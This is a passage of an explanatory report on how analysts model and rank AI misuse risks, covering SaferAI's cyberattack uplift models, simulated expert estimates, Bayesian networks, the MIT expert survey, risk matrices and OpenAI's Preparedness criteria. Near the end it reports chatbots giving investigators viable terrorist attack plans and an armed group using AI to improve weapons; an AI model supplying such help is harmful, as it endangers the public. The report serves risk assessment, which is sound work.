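### Breadth or depth?

Murray and colleagues call the approach of Wisakanto and colleagues systematic but say it results in a "potentially overwhelming" choice of scenarios. The thousands of possible pairs and groups of aspects support that criticism. Wisakanto and colleagues had already made the opposite complaint about tests of AI models in general, that they relied on a limited set of harms chosen in advance. That complaint predates SaferAI's method, but it applies to any short list that analysts study closely while ignoring everything else.

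The two teams agree more than this suggests. Murray and colleagues say at one point that their method is designed to map all possible scenarios, but they also accept that analysts can't model them all and don't need to. Wisakanto and colleagues call a complete list impossible and describe their procedure as sampling. They chose breadth because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

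Rough estimates make this breadth more affordable. Wisakanto and colleagues rate severity in six bands, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, using measures such as deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. They rate likelihood over a chosen period in nine bands. The highest covers odds from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. To choose a band, an assessor can break the likelihood into parts:

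```
P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists)
                      × P(misuse, if it exists)
                      × P(harm, if misuse occurs)
```

Invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, for example, multiply to give 1 in 1,000. A table then converts each pair of severity and likelihood bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors can choose a shallower procedure that covers only groups of aspects, or a deeper one that covers individual aspects and their interactions. Even so, Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the work could take more time and expertise than some organisations have.

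The summary for each group of aspects gives the highest risk level of any scenario in it, so a long list of mild scenarios cannot hide a severe one, as it might in an average. But a group of a hundred scenarios can receive the same level as a group of one. If each of the hundred has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance that at least one will happen is about 10 per cent. To notice such a build-up, readers need a separate table, which counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood.

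A study can also cover breadth and depth in separate stages. If assessors spend half an hour placing each of the 240 combinations in a band, the first stage takes 120 hours, or three working weeks. They could then spend up to a month on each of the ten that look most important and finish within a year. Studying all 240 at a month each would take 20 years.

A hurried judgement could put a serious pathway in too low a band, and nobody would look at it again. To test for this, the assessors could also study a random sample of the 230 combinations they dropped. If 4 out of 20 belonged among the most important, that would suggest the quick screening had missed about 46 in all, though a sample of 20 could only give a rough figure.

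## What have numerical models of AI misuse found?

To rank misuse pathways by risk, analysts have to estimate how often each attack would happen, how often it would succeed and how much damage it would do. One of the first attempts to do this for AI comes from SaferAI, the organisation that developed the method of combining actors, targets and vectors. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of cyberattack, first without AI and then with it. For each type, they calculated the expected damage per year:

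```
damage per year = number of attackers
                  × attempts per attacker per year
                  × probability of completing every step
                  × damage per successful attack
```

This is an expected loss, with frequency split into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes. The split separates two possible effects of AI, which can bring in new attackers or let existing ones attack more often. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues measured all harm in dollars, although they acknowledge that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people. A ranking by deaths could be quite different.

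### Ransomware without AI

The study's worked example is ransomware against small companies. Criminals break into a company's network, copy its data, encrypt the originals and demand payment. The attackers in this scenario are groups of about ten people with about $1 million to spend, and their targets have 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues estimated the baseline risk, with little or no use of AI, as follows:

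```
10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year
```

The success rate of 6.4 per cent is low because nine uncertain steps all have to succeed. Most of the steps are fairly easy on their own, but if each had a 74 per cent chance of success, all nine would succeed only about 7 per cent of the time.

The damage per attack consists of about $650,000 in recovery costs and $165,000 in ransom, assuming that 30 per cent of victims pay an average of $550,000. A survey by the security company Sophos suggests that more than half pay, but its figure may be higher because it asked companies about their worst attack. Even if 56 per cent paid, the total damage per attack would rise by only about 18 per cent.

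The numbers of groups and attempts are harder to check, because criminals don't publish them. Murray and colleagues tested their estimates by calculating what the criminals would earn. Each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. If all roughly 3,000 people in this business earned about that much, the total would be around $600 million. That is fairly close to the $813 million in ransom payments that the cryptocurrency-tracking company Chainalysis reported for 2024.

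This check supports the size of the total but not the separate factors. Twice as many attempts with half the success rate would produce the same income, but AI would affect the two cases differently. For example, a success rate of 6 per cent could rise tenfold, which is impossible for a rate that is already 60 per cent.

### Estimating the uplift

To estimate the uplift from AI, Murray and colleagues needed key risk indicators to connect a model's abilities to the factors in the formula. They looked at two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They linked each factor to one of these benchmarks and asked experts to estimate the factor's value if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

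Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part. For each factor and level of difficulty, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and revised them. With ten factors and five levels, each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, so the human panel covered only the scenario about ransomware against small companies.

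For the others, the team simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and having it produce estimates in each role. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues report results for two levels of AI. The "state of the art" level represents the best systems of October 2025. They based it on scores of 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. The "saturated" level represents a system that can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

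The next table compares the ransomware baseline with the simulated experts' most likely value for each factor. The last row is the product of the unrounded values, which is only a rough guide because it ignores the uncertainty in each factor.

| | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
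| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product per year | about $100 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

In the last column, no factor more than roughly doubles, yet the product is nearly six times the baseline. Small increases in several factors can together produce a large increase in risk.

To include the uncertainty, Murray and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. With the simulated experts, this gave the following yearly damage:

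| | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| AI that solves every task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million in the first row is not comparable to the baseline of $102 million, so the small gap between them does not show that AI added almost nothing. The baseline is a product of best estimates, while the $103 million is the most common result of a very lopsided distribution. One low value among the nine steps is enough to make the whole attack unlikely to succeed, so the most common total is low. A smaller number of very high totals pulls the average far above it.

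The range for the AI of October 2025 spans a factor of about 200, and the two ranges overlap almost entirely. The estimates therefore support the claim that AI increases the damage from this kind of attack much more strongly than they support any particular size of increase.

### Can a language model stand in for an expert?

Murray and colleagues compared the estimates that human and simulated experts gave for the small-company scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15 per cent. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70 per cent.

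Errors of that size compound quickly when the estimates are multiplied. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were each 70 per cent too low, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent of the right figure. The human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The dollar figures in the two tables above are therefore lower than the human panel expected.

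The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. This could be because they were more accurate, or because one language model played all five roles, so their estimates weren't independent. They sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one. This should not happen, because the instructions said that the hypothetical attacker's AI could solve every task up to and including the harder one.

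The human estimates are not a reliable standard either. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, even though the question was about the effect of adding AI. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38.

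In a 2026 paper from a workshop of 22 specialists, Jackson and colleagues also point out that simulated experts are the same kind of system as those whose danger they are supposed to estimate. As language models become more capable, their answers could become biased in ways that are hard to detect without real outcomes for comparison. Policymakers may also distrust such estimates, even if they are accurate.

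### Nine scenarios

In eight of the nine scenarios, the uplift estimates come entirely from simulated experts. The table lists all nine and orders the attackers from least to most capable.

| Attackers | Attack | Effect of AI in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Phishing and invoice fraud against smaller firms | Largest proportional increase in damage from the AI of October 2025 |
| Very small criminal groups | Data theft using bought passwords | Many more attacks, but no higher success rate with the AI of October 2025 |
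| Very small criminal groups | Stealing passwords for resale | Damage rises, although some factors fall |
| Organised criminal groups | Overloading online services | Damage rises, although some factors fall |
| Organised criminal groups | Ransomware against small companies | More attackers and more successful attacks |
| Organised criminal groups | Ransomware against large companies | Damage falls with the AI of October 2025 |
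| Leading cyber organisations | Sabotage of smaller infrastructure | Successful attacks rise more than for large infrastructure |
| Leading cyber organisations | Sabotage of large infrastructure | Little help with the hardest steps until AI solves every task |
| Top units of leading states | Espionage against defence companies | All four factors fall with the AI of October 2025 |

With the AI of October 2025, damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was higher still at the saturated level. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern by type of attacker. AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse.

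Phishing ranks first when each scenario is compared with its own baseline, but this ranking doesn't show which scenario adds the most damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI triples the damage from one kind of attack, from $10 million to $30 million, and raises the damage from another by a fifth, from $1 billion to $1.2 billion. The first has the larger relative uplift, but the second adds ten times as much damage and accounts for most of the total with or without AI.

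The evidence for ranking phishing first is also weak. Phishing works by deceiving people, which security specialists call social engineering, and neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests persuasion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had no suitable benchmark for it. The simulated experts had to use a model's performance on hacking puzzles to estimate how much it would improve a fraudulent email. In their written explanations, they cited abilities that language models do have, such as writing personal messages and collecting information about a target. But the benchmark score contributes little to that argument, and a more persuasive model with the same score would get the same estimate.

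The falls in damage for espionage and large-company ransomware are partly a product of the method. One explanation in the simulated experts' answers is that unreliable AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the simulated experts also tended to give much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this reduces the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, Murray and colleagues used a distribution in which the average depends on the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

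```
average = (a + 4m + b) / 6
```

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10, but could be anywhere from 5 to 75. The weighted average is (5 + 4 × 10 + 75)/6, or 20. If a simulated expert then gives 10 as the most likely number with AI, but a range of only 5 to 15, the average falls to 10. The model would show AI halving the number of attackers, even though the expert thinks AI changes nothing. The result for espionage is therefore poor evidence that AI makes top state hackers less dangerous.

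### Which factors drove the increase?

To divide the credit for each increase among the four factors, Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a result fairly among its contributors. Because the formula multiplies its factors, the method reduces to comparing logarithms. A factor's share of the change is:

```
share = log(value with AI / value without AI)
        / sum of the sizes of these logs for all four factors
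```

For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers, quadruples the probability of success and changes nothing else, the damage rises eightfold. The log of 4 is twice the log of 2, so the number of attackers accounts for a third of the increase on a log scale, and the probability of success accounts for two thirds.

No single factor was the main cause across the nine scenarios. A factor that accounted for most of the increase in one scenario could be irrelevant in another, or even reduce the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts said this was because more attempts would attract the police and attackers lacked the infrastructure for them.

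The most influential stages of an attack were breaking in, running malicious code, gaining wider access rights, moving between computers and causing the final damage. Their influence also varied from one scenario to another, so defenders cannot choose one stage to strengthen against every kind of AI-assisted attack.

The order of the hardest steps also changed with the level of AI. In the small-company scenario with the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' most likely values for the chance of success were lowest for running malicious code, at 61 per cent, and breaking in, at 66 per cent. With AI that solves every task, breaking in rose to 77 per cent, while moving between computers barely changed, at 71 per cent, and became the second-hardest step. A defence based on the first ranking could protect a step that is no longer the main obstacle.

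Murray and colleagues also paired scenarios with small and large targets to see whether AI would lead attackers to choose bigger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For infrastructure, the number of attackers aiming at large targets grew faster than the number aiming at small ones, especially at the saturated level, but the number of successful attacks grew less.

### What the figures can be used for

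Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They call the results illustrative rather than a forecast, but think they could help with relative judgements, such as which risks to address first. Even that seems optimistic for the scenarios that rely on simulated experts, because the way an expert states a range can turn an increase into a decrease.

The model also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI system, with no safeguards. Murray and colleagues say they could add another factor for the probability that attackers get past safeguards. In the small-company example, multiplying the most likely values suggests that the AI of October 2025 adds about $155 million a year in damage. If only one group in five could get past the safeguards, that would fall to about $31 million.

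We can learn little about catastrophes from these results. In the baseline for small companies, about 128 attacks succeed each year and none needs to cause much more than $1 million in damage, so the total damage could be large even if no single incident met California's threshold of $1 billion. Sabotage of large infrastructure is closer to that scale, because the attackers intend to cause billions of dollars in losses. But the experts estimated average damage and the uncertainty around it, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme losses are hard to judge this way.

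The study's levels of AI are also already out of date. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of Cybench in May 2024, and the study put the state of the art 17 months later at 55 per cent. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so by late 2026 the saturated level is probably the better guide to what attackers can use. Participants in the 2026 workshop also worried about benchmarks that models have saturated. Once a system solves every task, the risk model produces the same result for all its successors, even if they are much more capable. Analysts then need harder tests and a new round of expert estimates.

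### When one ability decides several steps

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps can give a badly wrong answer if the steps depend on one another. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, of the time. But if a single ability decides all five, an attacker who completes the first step will complete the rest, so the attack succeeds 50 per cent of the time, 16 times as often.

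Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose half of the attackers have a good AI system that gives them a 90 per cent chance at each step, and the other half have a poor one that gives them 10 per cent. The average for each step is still 50 per cent, but the chance of completing all five is:

```
0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.295
```

That is about 30 per cent, nearly ten times the figure for independent steps. Jackson and colleagues expect this kind of dependence to be common with language models, since a model good at writing malware is likely to be good at avoiding detection too.

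Dependence between steps can also change how attacks rank. If every step has a 50 per cent chance, a two-step attack succeeds 25 per cent of the time when the steps are independent, eight times as often as a five-step attack. If a single ability determines whether every step succeeds, both attacks succeed 50 per cent of the time. Modelling dependent steps as independent will therefore rank long, complicated attacks too low, including some of the most damaging.

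SaferAI's cyber models deal with part of the problem. The experts estimated the chance of each step on the condition that the attacker had completed the previous one and had AI with a given benchmark score *B*:

```
P(success) = P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1, B) × P(step 3 | step 2, B) × ...
```

If a single ability decides all five steps, the right answers are 50 per cent for the first step and 100 per cent for the rest, for a correct total of 50 per cent. But this works only if the experts raise their later estimates enough. An expert who considers each step separately and answers 50 per cent every time will still produce a total of 3 per cent.

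The benchmark score helps for the same reason. It separates attackers with a good AI system from those with a poor one, so the model doesn't average over them. However, two systems with the same score on hacking puzzles may differ in another ability that affects several steps.

Experts' uncertainty about different steps can be correlated too. If an expert has underestimated how much AI helps with one step, they have probably underestimated it for others. Drawing all the values in a run from the same expert keeps a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates together. But SaferAI treats the factors as independent within each expert's ranges, so a run can combine a very high value for one step with a very low value for another that depends on the same ability. This makes extreme totals rarer than they should be.

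Experts could estimate the correlations between factors, but the number of correlations grows much faster than the number of factors. For *n* factors, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five factors have 10 and ten factors have 45. The experts had already made 50 sets of estimates for the ten factors in the ransomware model. Adding 45 correlations would nearly double their work, and estimating them separately at all five levels of difficulty would require 225 correlations. Jackson and colleagues warn that uncertainty in these extra numbers could outweigh the benefit of including them. A model with fewer factors may therefore be better, even though it looks less detailed.

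### Should experts estimate the total directly?

Because the factors are so hard to combine, analysts could skip the formula, show experts everything known about a new AI system, and ask how much damage attackers would do with it in a year. The experts could account for effects that the formula leaves out, such as more criminals being drawn to a very profitable attack, or companies improving their defences when they are losing a lot of money. They could also use evidence that a benchmark score does not contain.

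SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier. Two experts asked for a total may imagine different attackers and victims, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or are answering different questions. Some older research on expert judgement also found that people estimated better when they broke a problem into parts. And a single total would not show which factor was responsible for the risk, so it would help little in choosing defences or deciding what to test next.

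These are good reasons to ask narrow questions, but they don't show that multiplying the answers gives a better total. Experts who agree on every step may still disagree about how the steps combine, and if the organisers choose the formula, the result won't show that disagreement. SaferAI concedes that combining the answers could cancel the gain from asking narrower questions. It has not yet compared this method with asking experts to estimate the total directly, mainly because experts' time is expensive, but it would like to use direct estimates to check its detailed models.

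The ransomware study suggests that direct estimates would have their own problems. The experts disagreed far more about quantities with no upper limit, such as total damage, than about probabilities. The fairest test would be to give both kinds of question to similar groups of experts and compare their answers with later losses. This is possible for common crimes such as ransomware, although the records are poor. For a catastrophe that has never happened, analysts would have to assume that the method that did better on common crimes would also do better there.

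### A network for cyber thresholds

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, suggest starting with a threshold for unacceptable risk and working out what could cause AI to cross it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain variables and the probabilities that connect them. When new evidence about one variable arrives, the network updates the others.

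In an experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54 per cent of people clicked on the link in an AI-written phishing message tailored to them, compared with 12 per cent for an ordinary message. If an analyst thinks there is, for example, a 30 per cent chance that a new AI system can write messages as effective as the tailored ones, the expected click rate is 0.3 × 54 + 0.7 × 12, or about 25 per cent.

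Now suppose the system passes a test that 90 per cent of capable systems pass, but also 20 per cent of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it is capable rises to:

```
(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66
```

The expected click rate rises to about 40 per cent. A full network would use this change to update the number of successful attacks and the probability of crossing the threshold. Apart from the two click rates, the numbers in this example are invented.

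SaferAI also represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks, but uses them mainly to calculate one total. The Berkeley proposal would include more of the surrounding conditions, such as how easily attackers can get the AI system and how well companies detect phishing. The white paper uses phishing to show how the variables could be drawn from published findings, and does not propose a definitive threshold.

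The evidence for such a network can be misleading. Jackson and colleagues cite industry figures showing that phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. Part of that rise came before language models were widely available, so attributing all of it to AI would exaggerate the uplift. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the security companies behind many reports have a commercial reason to overstate threats.

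Large networks are also hard to fill in. A variable that depends on five others, each with four states, needs probabilities for 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. And a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

### Looking for the expensive steps

A Google DeepMind team led by Rodriguez measured the cost of an attack instead of its chance of success. According to Murray and colleagues, the team chose representative attacks and asked experts how much each step would cost. The team defined a bottleneck as any step that needs at least 10 per cent of the attack's total resources, and measured how much AI reduces the cost of those steps.

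Suppose an attack takes 100 days of work, divided into steps of 50, 30, 15 and 5 days. The first three are bottlenecks. If AI halves the longest step, the attack takes 75 days, and a group with a fixed amount of time can carry out a third more attacks. If AI instead eliminates the shortest step, the attack still takes 95 days. A benchmark that tested only the shortest step would show a very strong ability that made little difference to attackers.

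The effort a step takes is sometimes easier to measure than its probability of success, because people can time a task with and without AI. But effort alone doesn't determine risk, because a step that takes little effort to attempt may still nearly always fail. Murray and colleagues put more weight on probability, partly because they think it applies to more kinds of risk.

Applying several methods to the same attacks would be useful. Jackson and colleagues argue that models can produce different damage estimates but identify the same defence as the most helpful, and that this can be enough for a decision. A shared result is weaker evidence if the models use the same benchmarks, experts or data, because they would then probably have the same errors. The workshop participants also noted that current models cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios, so their totals may be best read as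 lower limits on the risk.

### Biological risk

Numerical models of biological misuse have far less data to draw on. Luca Righetti, working partly with John Halstead, has estimated how hypothetical test results would change the risk of an AI-assisted attack. According to Murray and colleagues, one estimate assumes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, then calculates how much this would raise the probability that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic.

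The result depends heavily on the starting point. If everything else stays the same, an increase from 5 to 15 per cent triples the number of capable people, while an increase from 50 to 60 per cent adds only a fifth. The analyst also has to assume how many of those people would ever want to attack, which laboratory tests can't measure.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses how SaferAI's method could be used for biological risk. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage of an attack, and a Monte Carlo simulation would combine their estimates, as in the cyber models. But the biological experts would have to reason mostly about attacks that have not happened, because they have no database comparable to the decades of recorded incidents that cyber experts can use to check their estimates. The paper recommends that the experts include specialists in biological weapons and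 in defending against them, as well as people who can judge what a benchmark score means in a real laboratory.

Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of attacks sets an upper limit on how frequent they have been in recent years. But attackers had little help from AI for almost all of that period, so the record limits estimates of the baseline risk much more than estimates of the uplift from AI.

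## How do experts, developers and regulators decide which misuse risks come first?

Numerical models cover only a few kinds of misuse, and their figures are least reliable for the attacks that could kill the most people. Developers and governments still have to choose what to test for and guard against, so they use simpler methods. They survey experts, apply checklists, or write a short list of feared attacks into a policy or a law.

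### The MIT survey

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

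The survey covered the 24 categories of risk in MIT's AI Risk Repository. For each category they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

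The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no further safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
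|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

Only "weapons and cyberattacks" consists entirely of misuse. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from an attacker, an accident or an AI system with goals of its own. The two categories overlap, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a biological weapon made with AI could belong in either. "Competitive dynamics" refers to races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers only falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently.

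Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and three of the risks in the table. None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent.

### How firm is the ranking?

Three quarters of the list can pass the 10 per cent threshold, so it does little to set priorities. Saeri and colleagues call it a "descriptive reference level" and warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could move a risk across it. The survey's estimates also range from about 5 to 21.5 per cent, a factor of about four, so a threefold error in one of them could move a risk from near the bottom of the list to the top. The frequencies of the reactor accidents that SOARCA studied at Surry differed by a factor of more than 600, so an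 error of that size could leave most of that ranking unchanged.

Even within the top five, the average severities differ by only 0.05, and the intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap. Those intervals describe how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, depending on how many knew the subject, so the ratings of two risks can also differ because different people gave them.

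The averages also hide disagreement, which was greatest over the probability of catastrophe. A hypothetical average of 20 per cent could come from everyone answering 20, or from a fifth of the panel answering 80 and the rest answering 5, in which case nobody's estimate matches the published figure.

The ranking changes when the experts assume pragmatic mitigations. Their estimate for competitive dynamics falls by about 10 percentage points to 7 per cent, below environmental harm at 12 per cent. The experts may think races between developers are easier to control, but Saeri and colleagues note that risks with higher starting values also had more room to fall. They described the mitigations only briefly, so each expert may have had different policies in mind.

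The definition of catastrophe also affects the result. After a pilot test, the team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Under the original threshold, experts would presumably have rated a catastrophe from those risks as close to certain. The top level also has no upper limit, so an attack that kills a million people counts the same as one that kills a billion.

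The absolute figures are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. The experts did not estimate the combined risk, and the risks are probably correlated, which would lower that figure. Still, if 85 per cent seems implausible, that is a reason to doubt some of the individual estimates.

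The high ranking of weapons and cyberattacks is the most robust result. They are near the top by average severity and by chance of catastrophe in both scenarios. They also came first when each expert chose the three risks that worried them most, with 26.8 per cent of the panel including them. Overreliance on AI, by contrast, came eighth on that question but only twentieth by severity.

Putting weapons and cyberattacks in the leading group is therefore reasonable. However, the category ranges from national programmes for autonomous weapons to individuals misusing a commercial chatbot, so a developer can't use the survey to choose between testing for cyberattacks and biological weapons. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that risks this large require stronger controls. That conclusion depends on how high the estimates are, so it could be right even if the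 ranking is wrong.

### Can a risk matrix put risks in the wrong order?

The survey asked experts to choose among broad levels of harm, as many companies do when they assess risk. Companies often combine these levels with levels of likelihood in a grid called a risk matrix, which rates each combination as, for example, "medium" or "high". The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

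In this invented example, a pathway is "likely" if its probability is at least 1 per cent a year, and "severe" if it would cause at least 10,000 deaths. The matrix rates a pathway "high" if it is both and "medium" if it is only one.

| | Pathway F | Pathway G |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 1.1% (likely) | 0.9% (unlikely) |
| Deaths if it happens | 11,000 (severe) | 900,000 (severe) |
| Rating | High | Medium |
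| Expected deaths per year | 121 | 8,100 |

Pathway G has 67 times the expected deaths of F but gets the lower rating. F is just above both boundaries, while G is just below one, and the matrix ignores how far G is above the other. Cox found that matrices do worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe risks are rarer. A matrix can then do worse than ranking the risks at random. Catastrophic misuse probably fits this pattern, since small attacks are far more common than very large ones.

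A related problem is that the survey's severity scores treat the five levels as evenly spaced, although "substantial" physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties and "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm (level 3) has an average severity of 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of causing negligible harm (level 1) or catastrophic harm (level 5). Yet the first would cause at most 99 casualties, while the second has a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a million people.

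The case for broad bands is that precise numbers can be worse when data are poor. Nobody can tell whether an unprecedented attack has a 0.9 or a 1.1 per cent chance of happening this year, so giving either figure suggests knowledge that doesn't exist. Wisakanto and colleagues also make it practical to cover a long list of scenarios by using bands, which experts can choose quickly.

Well-designed bands can also limit ranking errors. Suppose every band covers a factor of ten on both scales, and the analyst rates each pathway by adding the numbers of its two bands. Two pathways with the same rating can then differ in expected harm by almost a factor of 100. But a pathway can outrank one with greater expected harm only if their ratings differ by one, and the greater harm is then less than ten times the smaller. If the ratings differ by two or more, the order is right as long as each pathway is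 in the correct bands. This guarantee fails if the top band has no upper limit, as with the survey's definition of catastrophe. Analysts should also move any pathway near a boundary into the adjacent band and check whether its priority changes.

### OpenAI's five criteria

AI developers mostly set priorities by asking what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that create new risks of severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria for deciding which abilities to track. An ability has to meet all five, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

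| Criterion | Meaning | What it could exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Analysts can identify a path from the ability to severe harm | Pathways nobody has worked out yet |
| Measurable | Tests can show whether a model has the ability | Abilities that are hard to test |
| Severe | Thousands of people could die or be gravely injured, or losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars | Smaller attacks that add up |
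| Net new | The harm was not possible on that scale, or at that cost, without advanced AI | Attacks with a high baseline risk |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once or cannot undo it | Slow harms that people could still reverse |

Three kinds of ability met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI placed nuclear and radiological weapons in a lower tier for further research.

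Requiring a risk to meet all five criteria keeps the list short but makes it easy to miss an important risk. Suppose, for example, that assessors correctly recognise each criterion 90 per cent of the time and that their errors are independent. A risk that truly meets all five would pass only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

The requirement that a risk be measurable is the hardest to defend as a guide to which risks matter. The rule is practical because a developer can't set a test threshold for an ability it can't test, but the difficulty of testing an ability doesn't affect how much harm that ability could do. SaferAI had a similar problem with phishing because it found no benchmark that measured persuasion. An analyst could list such risks separately as ones that still need tests, much as OpenAI does with its research tier.

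OpenAI also removed mass manipulation and disinformation from the tracked risks in 2025. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), the company no longer considered them a critical risk and planned to handle them through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models. In the MIT survey later that year, experts chose AI-driven disinformation and influence third most often as a top concern. The two lists can differ without either being mistaken, because the experts could choose a risk for any reason, while OpenAI was selecting sudden or irreversible harms.

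### What about guns and bombs?

Some people who study terrorism have criticized the focus on unusual weapons. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and should hire terrorism experts to help. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, finds that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, accessible and reliable technology, and describes many of the expected AI threats as hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that AI's effects on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

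Some evidence points to a cumulative effect. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria, who said the group had used leading AI systems to improve its weapons and tactics and to learn from failed attacks. The article also says that the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that four major chatbots had given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. Neither finding measures uplift, because the former members had no comparison group without AI, and the chatbots' plans may not be much better than what a determined attacker could find elsewhere.

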